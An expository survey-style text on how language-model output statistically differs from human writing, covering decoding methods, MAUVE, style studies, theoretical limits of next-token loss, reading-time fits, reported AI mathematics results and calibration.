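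The most probable text is very unlike human text, even though the model learned its probabilities from human text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but the probability of that sequence is below 1 in $10^{22}$. Almost everyone who tosses the coin 100 times will get around 40 tails. Similarly, human writers regularly use somewhat unlikely words, and a long passage without any is abnormal. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that writers do this because they avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models with the same training objective would not solve the problem. They also found that each time a phrase is repeated, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, which makes loops self-reinforcing.

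Sampling at temperature 1 had the opposite fault. GPT-2's samples had almost twice the perplexity of human text, but the two would have been about equal if the model had learned the human distribution exactly. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together get too much probability. Once one of them appears, the model has to continue from it. For example, one sample about whales included a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

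Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts off these tokens. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. After "So long and thanks for", a threshold of 0.9 would remove "that", the least likely of the four candidates, and raise "all" from 0.44 to about 0.48. Holtzman and colleagues used 0.95, and the perplexity was close to the human figure.

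### Measuring the whole gap

Cutting off unlikely tokens prevents the program from writing some of the things that people write. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a score that accounts for both kinds of error. If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ is the model's, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)$ is large when the model often produces text that people would hardly ever write, as with the program that prints garbage 99% of the time. $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$ is large when people write things that the model would hardly ever produce, as with the program that can only print essays from a store.

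Either divergence is infinite if one side assigns zero probability to something that the other can produce. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both distributions with a mixture of the two:

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

For each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it computes $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda)$ and converts them into a point with the coordinates

$$\left( e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| R_\lambda)} \right)$$

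where $c$ is a scaling constant. The points form a curve, and the score is the area under it. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and lower the more they differ.

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so in practice researchers estimate the score from samples:

1. They collect passages from people and from the model, 5,000 generated passages in the original experiments.
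2. They use a language model such as GPT-2 to turn each passage into a vector of numbers.
3. They sort the vectors into clusters and count what share of the human and model passages falls into each.
4. They compute the curve from these shares.

For example, the MAUVE score would fall if a cluster of repetitive passages held 1% of the human texts and 20% of the model's. Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE agreed with human judgements of quality better than earlier measures did, and that larger models generally scored closer to human text. But a high score only means the two sets of texts fall into the same clusters in similar proportions. Differences that the vectors don't capture don't affect the score.

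### Varied words and stock phrases

The models in those experiments were trained only to predict text. Most recent comparisons use post-trained assistants, and one difference they report is that the assistants' vocabulary is more varied than people's. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave 240 people an essay question from an English exam about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. Half were native speakers, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each.

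The models wrote longer essays, so the researchers averaged the number of different words in each run of 50. All eight human groups averaged between 38 and 39. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 41 to 42, and the newer GPT-4.5 and o4-mini averaged 44 and 45. Using four measures that don't depend on length, a classifier correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays as human or ChatGPT, although it couldn't tell native speakers from non-native ones. The study used only one question, and Kendro and colleagues note that people paid a flat fee may have hurried.

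*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) seems to contradict this. In peer reviews of scientific papers, distinct words made up 73% of all words in human reviews and 57% to 70% in reviews by 12 models. But the human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516. Longer texts repeat more words, so length may account for much of the difference.

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, found that LLM text repeated phrases more than human writing did. The paper compared a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with a passage of about the same length, some 31,000 words, from *The Education of Henry Adams*. In the Adams passage, 99% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 76% in the memoir. The phrase "as an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir, while Adams's most frequent three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. Adams is an unusually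 polished writer, but Massaro found a similar gap between a mixed collection of human writing (89%) and one of LLM writing (69%), each eight million words long.

These results are compatible with those of Kendro and colleagues, because a writer can avoid repeating a word within a paragraph and still use the same stock phrases on every page. The memoir also dates from the period of GPT-3.5, which Tanaka-Ishii found to be more repetitive than people. Massaro goes further and argues that fewer phrases mean fewer ideas. This assumes that different wording carries different meaning, which Massaro admits is a coarse assumption.

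In some kinds of writing, people repeat words on purpose. Chen and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Scale-free Characteristics of Multilingual Legal Texts and the Limitations of LLMs*, measured how strongly words cluster. They split each text into segments and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each word's count per segment. Across words, $\sigma$ grows roughly as $\mu^{\alpha}$. The Taylor exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5 for shuffled text and higher if words come in bursts. It averaged 0.647 for American court opinions, 0.581 for opinions by ChatGPT and 0.576 for literature, so ChatGPT's opinions were more like novels than like the courts' opinions in this respect. In their figures for court opinions, the courts' text gained new words faster than ChatGPT's, with Heaps exponents of 0.622 and 0.567, although they say that GPT text gains new words faster than legal text.

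In nearly all these studies, the models' texts are also more like one another than human texts are. Matching the human average is therefore not enough, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) counts too little variety as a failure to simulate human language. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that writing with language models also makes people's styles more similar, without changing the overall meaning.

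### What post-training changes

Tanaka-Ishii, Kendro and colleagues, and Chen and Tanaka-Ishii all tested OpenAI's post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the gaps come from prediction training or from post-training. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, could separate the two because Meta publishes Llama 3 both as a base model and in an instruction-tuned version. They took human texts ranging from TV scripts to academic articles and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the models' continuations with the human second passages on 66 features of grammar and style, for 8,290 texts.

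The base Llama models used most features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned Llamas and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "dances around the ring, evading heavy blows") 5.3 times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Simple classifiers could tell most of the tuned models' writing from people's at least 93% of the time, but only about 75% of the time for the base Llamas. More complex classifiers did better on the base models too, so the base models' writing also differs from people's, though less obviously.

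Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the style comes largely from instruction tuning. They can't say which part, since the companies don't document the process, but they mention human raters' preferences and training tasks such as summarisation as possibilities. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar shift in essays that people wrote with help from language models. These essays had half as many pronouns as unaided essays and 14% more nouns.

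Tuning doesn't simply exaggerate the base model's habits. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a base Llama model used four em dashes in ten essays and its instruction-tuned version used none. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), which studied dialogue with sixteen models, tuned models shared more sentence structure with the previous turn than base models did, but they reused less of it once the analysis controlled for the structures they were producing anyway. So tuned models may mostly be drawing on common structures rather than copying the other speaker.

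### Less human and more capable

A model can become more capable while its text becomes less like human text, so such gaps don't necessarily mean that a model is less competent than its prose suggests. Tanaka-Ishii found that GPT-4o-mini was closer to human text than GPT-5, which is far more capable. Kendro and colleagues found that the newer ChatGPT models were further from human writing than the older ones. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the Llama models with 70 billion parameters were no closer to human style than those with 8 billion, although the larger models do better on other benchmarks. Each comparison covers only a few models, and none shows that capability causes the gap.

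This is unsurprising because post-training is meant to produce useful answers, and the average web page is not a useful answer. A model that made fewer mistakes than most writers would also be easier to distinguish from them.

Some statistics do track performance. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, start from the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, these numbers define a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Two points lie close together if the model expects much the same continuation in both places. The share of pairs that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other grows roughly as

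$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d}$$

and $d$ is the correlation dimension. If $d$ is 2, doubling the distance gives four times as many close pairs, and if $d$ is 6.5, it gives about 90 times as many. Well-trained models put encyclopedia articles at about 6.5. Shuffled texts typically score above 10 and highly repetitive ones below 2.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately bad answers to twenty questions. The normal answers had an average correlation dimension of 5.04, compared with 4.51 for bland answers, 3.96 for incoherent ones and 3.80 for repetitive ones. Perplexity was less useful because it was lower for repetitive and bland answers but higher for incoherent ones. They also had eight models continue a list of random names. Ranking the models by the correlation dimension of their output gave nearly the same order as a benchmark of long-text writing, with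 a rank correlation of 0.952. Eight models is a small sample, and the experiment didn't compare models with people. But it checked the statistic against performance, which the studies of human likeness mostly don't do.

A difference in style can also be a failure at the task. Reinhart and colleagues asked for the same style, and a TV script full of "tapestry" and "camaraderie" is not in that style. This is evidence that the tuned models were worse at imitation, at least with that prompt, but not that they were worse at arithmetic or at following an argument. For court opinions, the low Taylor exponent would matter if it came from ChatGPT using several terms for the same thing, since lawyers repeat terms to avoid ambiguity. Someone would have to read the opinions to check whether it did.

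## Low next-token loss: what it guarantees and what it can hide

Word frequencies, repeated phrases and features of style each capture one property of a text. Next-token loss, which developers minimise when they train a base model, depends on every token. If a model reached the lowest possible loss, its distribution would be the same as that of human text, so its output would match human writing on every statistic. No real model reaches that loss. At best, developers can hope for the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, and mathematicians have worked out some of the consequences of reaching it.

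### Tests that a trained model must pass

The strongest result is a theorem by Cao and Vempala about distinguishers, which are tests that try to tell a model's text from real text. Take a real document, cut it at some point, and have the model write the next $k$ tokens. A distinguisher $d$ reads the opening and the $k$ tokens and outputs 1 or 0. It might output 1 if the continuation contains an unmatched bracket, for example. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model and for the real document, averaged over documents and cutting points:

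$$a = \Pr[d = 1 \mid \text{model's tokens}] - \Pr[d = 1 \mid \text{real tokens}]$$

If 7% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones have an unmatched bracket, a distinguisher that checks for unmatched brackets has an advantage of 0.05. Distinguishers can test for more than punctuation. Cao and Vempala point out that many benchmarks for correctness or logical coherence also check whether text has some property of the training text.

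The proof starts from the observation that any successful distinguisher shows how to lower the loss. If the distinguisher outputs 1 too often for the model's text, one can make those continuations less likely. Write $q(s)$ for the probability that the model gives to a block $s$ of $k$ tokens after a certain opening. The improved model uses

$$q'(s) = \frac{q(s)\, e^{-a\,d(s)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one again. With an advantage of 0.05, every block with an unmatched bracket has its probability multiplied by about 0.95 before the rescaling, so their share falls from 7% to roughly 6.7%. Cao and Vempala prove that this step lowers the loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token. For blocks of ten tokens that is only 0.00006 nats, but one can repeat the step for as long as some distinguisher still works.

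Developers do not need to find the distinguisher. The improved model consists of the old model, the distinguisher and some extra memory, so it is only slightly larger than the old one. Suppose a developer finds the lowest-loss model of one size, and allowing a slightly larger size hardly lowers the loss. Then no small distinguisher can have much of an advantage over the first model, because adding it would have lowered the loss more. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so large drops can happen at only a limited number of sizes. A developer who picks a size at random from a long enough range will probably avoid them.

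The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. With probability at least 0.9, a developer who minimises the loss at just two sizes obtains a model that no distinguisher of size up to $\ell$ can tell from the training text with an advantage above $\epsilon$. The distinguisher must itself be a recurrent network with a limited running time. The size that the model needs is at most of the order of

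$$\frac{k^2(\ell + k)}{\epsilon^4}$$

and does not depend on the length of the document. Halving the permitted advantage multiplies this bound by 16.

Cao and Vempala give the example of a training set of mathematical derivations that a small network can check. This network is a distinguisher that outputs 1 when it finds a mistake. If the training derivations are all correct, it never outputs 1 for them, so it can output 1 for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's derivations. The model must then write correct derivations of up to $k$ tokens nearly every time, even though developers trained it only to predict tokens. Matching the training text guarantees a kind of competence in this case because one of the tests the model must pass checks for correctness.

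### Where the guarantee stops

The proof relies heavily on this running memory, but nearly all current language models are transformers, which don't have it. The theorem also assumes the developer finds the true minimum of the loss. In practice, developers adjust the network in small steps that lower the loss and stop when they run out of time or money. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text a developer would need.

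Running time is a more serious obstacle. To compute its probabilities, the improved model goes through every possible block of $k$ tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ blocks of five. The bound on the model's running time is exponential in $k$, and exponential time seems unavoidable for some texts, such as sentences that state a large number and then its prime factors. A small program can check such a sentence by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. By the theorem, a model of moderate size can pass the check, but it may take exponentially long to write the sentence.

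Finally, the openings all come from the training text, and a user's prompt may be unlike anything in it. The advantage is also an average over cutting points, so even for ordinary documents, a fault that appears at only a few points has little effect on it. The program that rolls a die and prints garbage 99% of the time would do well on long documents, since it recovers after a few human words.

For models that have not reached the minimum, Cao and Vempala give a simpler bound, which holds for any kind of model and for distinguishers of any size. If the model's loss is $\delta$ nats per token above the entropy of the text, then

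$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{k\delta}{2}}$$

With an excess loss $\delta$ of 0.01 nats per token, a distinguisher that sees ten tokens can have an advantage of at most 0.22. The limit rises to 0.71 for 100 tokens and to 1, the largest possible advantage, for 200. A small excess loss therefore guarantees that short passages are hard to distinguish from human text, but guarantees much less about long ones. Nobody can calculate $\delta$ for a real model, because nobody knows the entropy of English.

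### How much the tester can see

Whether a model passes also depends on what the tester has access to. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, studied this for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will be alive in five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can look up the true probability and compare. Instead, one can use the program to simulate outcomes. If it gives patient $i$ a 70% chance, one tosses a coin that lands on "survives" 70% of the time. Write $o_i$ for the real outcome and $\tilde{o}_i$ for the simulated one. The program is outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher $A$ in some chosen class satisfies

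$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o_i) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\big| \le \epsilon$$

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the program, and define four levels of access.

| Level | What the board can see |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files, each with a real or simulated outcome |
| Sample access | Also the program's prediction for each of these patients |
| Oracle access | Also its predictions for any other patients the board enters |
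| Code access | Also the program's code |

Giving the board more access can reveal more faults. Suppose half of a group of similar patients survive, and the program predicts a 90% chance of survival for those with even file numbers and 10% for those with odd ones. Half of the simulated patients also survive, so a board that doesn't think to sort the files by number won't notice the fault. A board that sees the predictions can find that only half of the patients given 90% lived. Passing at this second level, where the board sees the predictions, is equivalent to being calibrated within many groups of patients at once.

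The two upper levels are harder to satisfy. If the distinguishers are circuits of size $s$, a predictor of size about $s/\epsilon^2$ can pass at the first two levels. At the oracle level, the best construction that Dwork and colleagues found has size about $s \cdot q^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$, where $q$ is the number of predictions the board can request. They also prove, under plausible assumptions, that the predictor's size at the upper levels can't be polynomial in both the distinguishers' size and $1/\epsilon$. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those used in American courts, should be able to query the program and not just see its past predictions.

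Even a program that passes at every level may contain no information about the causes of what it predicts. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups from their files. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes, even if the board can read its code. It is the best predictor anyone with limited computing power could build, but the real process involves no chance.

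### Mistakes that barely raise the loss

Cao and Vempala's bound weakens with length because the loss is an average. A model can make a decisive mistake at one token and recover the cost over the others. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that this must happen in a wide class of transformers. Their task is to copy a string of bits. After 01010 and a stop symbol, the model should write 01010. The argument runs as follows:

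1. Suppose the model copies some string confidently and correctly, however long the string gets.
2. Flip one bit of the string. By an earlier theorem about these transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the input hardly changes the output probabilities, so for a long enough string the flip has almost no effect.
3. The model therefore still writes the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
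4. The wrong bit costs a lot, but the cost has a fixed upper limit because computers don't store probabilities of exactly zero. Averaged over a longer and longer string, it becomes negligible.

Suppose a model assigns 99.9% probability to each bit it writes in a string of 1,000 bits. Its perplexity on the original string is 1.001. On the altered string, it assigns the flipped bit a probability of only 0.1%, which adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but raises the perplexity to only 1.008. That is close to the perfect score of 1, yet the model always gets the altered string wrong if it picks the more probable bit at each step. Further training would hardly help, because the error adds too little to the average loss to produce much correction.

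Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that they trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, using strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability that either model would copy the final one fell sharply, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. The problem comes from averaging the loss across tokens, so a measure that counted only the tokens that matter might avoid it.

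Another weakness remains even if there is only one token to predict. The loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its answer the probability $c$. Its loss is

$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a) \ln(1-c)$$

Here are two such models, and the first one again at a higher temperature.

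| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| First, at temperature 3.1 | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 1.38 |

The second model has lower perplexity, although it makes twice as many mistakes. The first model's loss is about as bad as that of a model that always assigns 50%, because each of its rare errors adds 6.9 nats to its total loss. At 99.9% confidence, the first model would need an accuracy of almost 93% to match the second model's loss. Raising its temperature cuts its loss by more than half without changing which answers it rates most probable. The penalty is reasonable if someone will rely on the probabilities, since a person who bet at the first model's odds would soon be ruined. But if only the answers matter, the first model is better despite its higher loss.

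Veličković and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real training run. They trained a transformer to classify strings of up to 16 bits by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, lower loss went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst losses and was also one of the most confident.

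### Better predictors that are less like readers

People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so reading times can be used to compare a model's expectations with a person's. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it, and next-token loss is the average surprisal. Until about 2020, researchers found that surprisals from models with lower loss predicted reading times better. Models seemed to become more like human readers as they improved.

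Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people reading ten stories and ten people reading newspaper editorials. They measured how much each model's surprisals improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already accounted for factors like word length. In all three families, the smallest model helped most, and each step up in size made the fit worse. Compared with the readers, the large models predicted names, nouns and adjectives too easily. In a follow-up that varied the amount of training text, Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fitted best after about two billion tokens, which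 is a tiny amount by current standards.

Newer work by Oh and Linzen (2025), *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, suggests two explanations, both of which involve models remembering too much. First, models retain more facts than people do. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, but a large model has learned this from its training data and can easily predict the word. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Second, models have a near-perfect memory of the text in front of them. People stumble over a sentence such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models show only mild difficulty.

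Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs or follows the one before it. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word the first time they reach it, so their eyes have to start moving on before the brain has fully processed the preceding words. In records of 470 people reading 55 passages, the frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated with reading times better than those of longer sequences did. Michaelov and Levy also tracked ten models through training. The models' surprisals generally fitted reading times best when they most resembled these simple statistics, and the fit declined as the models learned more complex patterns. Both explanations rest mainly on correlations, and both could be partly right.

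Exposure to the test passages during training doesn't seem to explain the effect, since *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that it persists when researchers filter those passages out. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans. Beyond a certain point, a model that fits what people write more closely is a worse model of what they expect as they read. Low loss therefore can't be taken as evidence that a model processes language as people do.

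### The same loss with different abilities

Two models can also have the same loss but differ in what they can do. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using text generated from a random grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196. Their models predicted a missing token from the words on both sides of it, rather than the next token. They then tested whether a probe trained on each model's internal representation of a sentence could recover the grammatical category at a certain place in the sentence's structure.

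| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities. A large enough transformer could implement it. The table has perfect loss but did worst on both tasks, so the normally trained model must represent something about the grammar that is useful elsewhere and hard to extract from the correct probabilities alone.

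Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler language, in which every sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The model has to fill in one missing bracket. It can count how many more brackets there are of one kind than of the other, or it can use a large collection of random features that happen to give the right answer for every sentence in the language. Both methods achieve a perfect loss, but only counting helps with a new task, such as measuring the imbalance in an arbitrary string. They prove that counting is the "flatter" solution, meaning roughly that small changes to the network's parameters affect the loss less. They also prove that ordinary training tends to drift towards flat solutions once the loss has stopped falling. In their experiments, flatter models did better on other tasks, and so did larger models with the same loss.

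These languages were artificial, but similar discrepancies occur on real text, where no model gets close to the minimum loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied a setting called weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each training step. For a model with a billion parameters and a long training run, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but the model trained with 0.3 did better after further training on reasoning tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a model that had a slightly lower training loss than a rival design but did worse on other tasks.

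Loss is still a generally useful guide to ability. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven models trained on altered versions of the same text. All seven did better on average across five benchmarks, and the paper concludes that lower loss generally helps, although the order by loss did not exactly match the order by accuracy. The exceptions mostly involve models with similar losses. A gap as large as the one between a word-pair model and a modern transformer is good evidence of a difference in ability, but a small gap is weak evidence. Even a model that almost always produces valid next tokens can lack an accurate map of the streets it describes.

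### Human errors and how models get past them

A model that matched human text perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes. If 5% of the derivations in Cao and Vempala's training set were wrong, a model that wrote only correct ones would be easy to distinguish from the training text, and further training to reduce the loss would push its error rate up towards 5%.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, and a model learns the combined distribution of their answers exactly. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. The proof assumes every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. Real writers choose their subjects, which can help the model. If a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their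 own field and 50% of the time in the other's, each averages 70% over both. But if each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates them exactly will be right 90% of the time in both fields.

Predicting text can also require more ability than writing it did. The factoring sentences, for example, are easy to write for someone who starts with the primes. Exact imitation therefore limits a model's performance on tasks that people attempted directly, but it doesn't limit every ability to the human level.

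Sampling at a low temperature can also let a model outperform the experts it imitates. Suppose players choose the best move in a position 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over six worse moves. An exact imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which is the best one. This is like taking a vote among the players, which removes errors that differ from player to player.

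Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with transformers of 50 million parameters, trained on the written moves of online chess games without the rules or a view of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but they did not surpass those players at high temperatures. The third model did not surpass its players at any temperature, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions in which a blunder would have badly hurt the chances of winning.

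Voting can't correct a mistake that most people share. If 60% of writers give the same wrong answer, an exact imitator is wrong 60% of the time, and the same model at a temperature near zero is wrong every time. Voting also doesn't help with a question nobody has answered. But by 2026, AI models were settling such questions in large numbers. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In September, Scientific American reported that another OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion sometimes "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI certified the proof with Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

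On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of full solutions at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof covers every dimension, while people had proved the conjecture only in two. 杨 (2026) writes in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

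The same report describes a case in which imitation would have led to the wrong answer. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that any method of solving a certain kind of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. An OpenAI system proved it false, and Lean confirmed the proof. A model that matched what experts had written would have kept treating the hypothesis as probably true.

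These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, because the systems behind them do much more than reproduce a distribution. Such models get post-training that rewards correct solutions, and they can attempt a problem many times. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for the Navier-Stokes proof and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The October release needed far less, on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. A proof checker also applies a different standard from next-token loss, since it accepts any valid proof, however unlike human writing. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the ability comes from learning to predict text and how much from the later stages. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts,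 for only ten of the proofs.

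## Calibration: probabilities that match frequencies

A model's next-token loss reflects both how much it knows and how far anyone can rely on its probabilities. Calibration concerns only the probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days for which she gives 80%, and so on. Write $f$ for her forecast, and let $y$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She is calibrated if, for every probability $t$ that she uses,

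$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f = t\,] = t$$

The statistician Philip Dawid introduced calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) recount in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

### Calibration is not knowledge

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. Half of the days there start cloudy, and it rains on 50% of those days and 10% of the others. A second forecaster who checks the sky each morning and forecasts 50% or 10% accordingly is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful.

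The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, picks up the difference:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always gives 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. The observant forecaster averages 0.25 on cloudy days and 0.09 on clear days, or 0.17 overall.

To see where the improvement comes from, group the days by forecast. Let $n_k$ be the number of days with forecast $f_k$, $o_k$ the share of those days on which it rained, and $\bar{o}$ the share of all days on which it rained. Within a group, the average squared error is $(f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

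$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is high if the forecaster can separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

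| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% if cloudy, 10% if clear | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 90% if cloudy, 10% if clear | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100% on every wet day, 0% on every dry day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 90% on cloudy days can tell wetter days from drier ones as well as the observant forecaster can, but she exaggerates, so she scores worse than the forecaster who always says 30%. Anyone with her records could correct this by reading her 90% as 50%. Relabelling wouldn't help the forecaster who always says 30%, because that forecast is the same every day.

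A language model can also be calibrated but contain little knowledge. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models predicting each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated for the next word, although they mostly produced gibberish.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Developers don't train base models to be calibrated, but correcting miscalibration is an easy way to lower the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower the probability of its favoured answer to 60% on all these questions and scale up the alternatives from a total of 30% to 40%. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats, when the favoured answer is right, and fall by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288 nats, when it is wrong. On average, the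 loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per answer. Once the confidence is 60%, no further adjustment of this kind lowers the average loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its loss. They assume that training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, much as Cao and Vempala's proof rules out any small distinguisher that would lower the loss. This assumption is plausible but only partly proved.

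An adjustment may be hard to learn if the answer is longer than one token. To make "The capital of France is Paris" less likely, the model has to shift its probabilities from the first token on, before it has written the answer. It can do this only if it can already predict how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers, whether or not it can identify the right answer.

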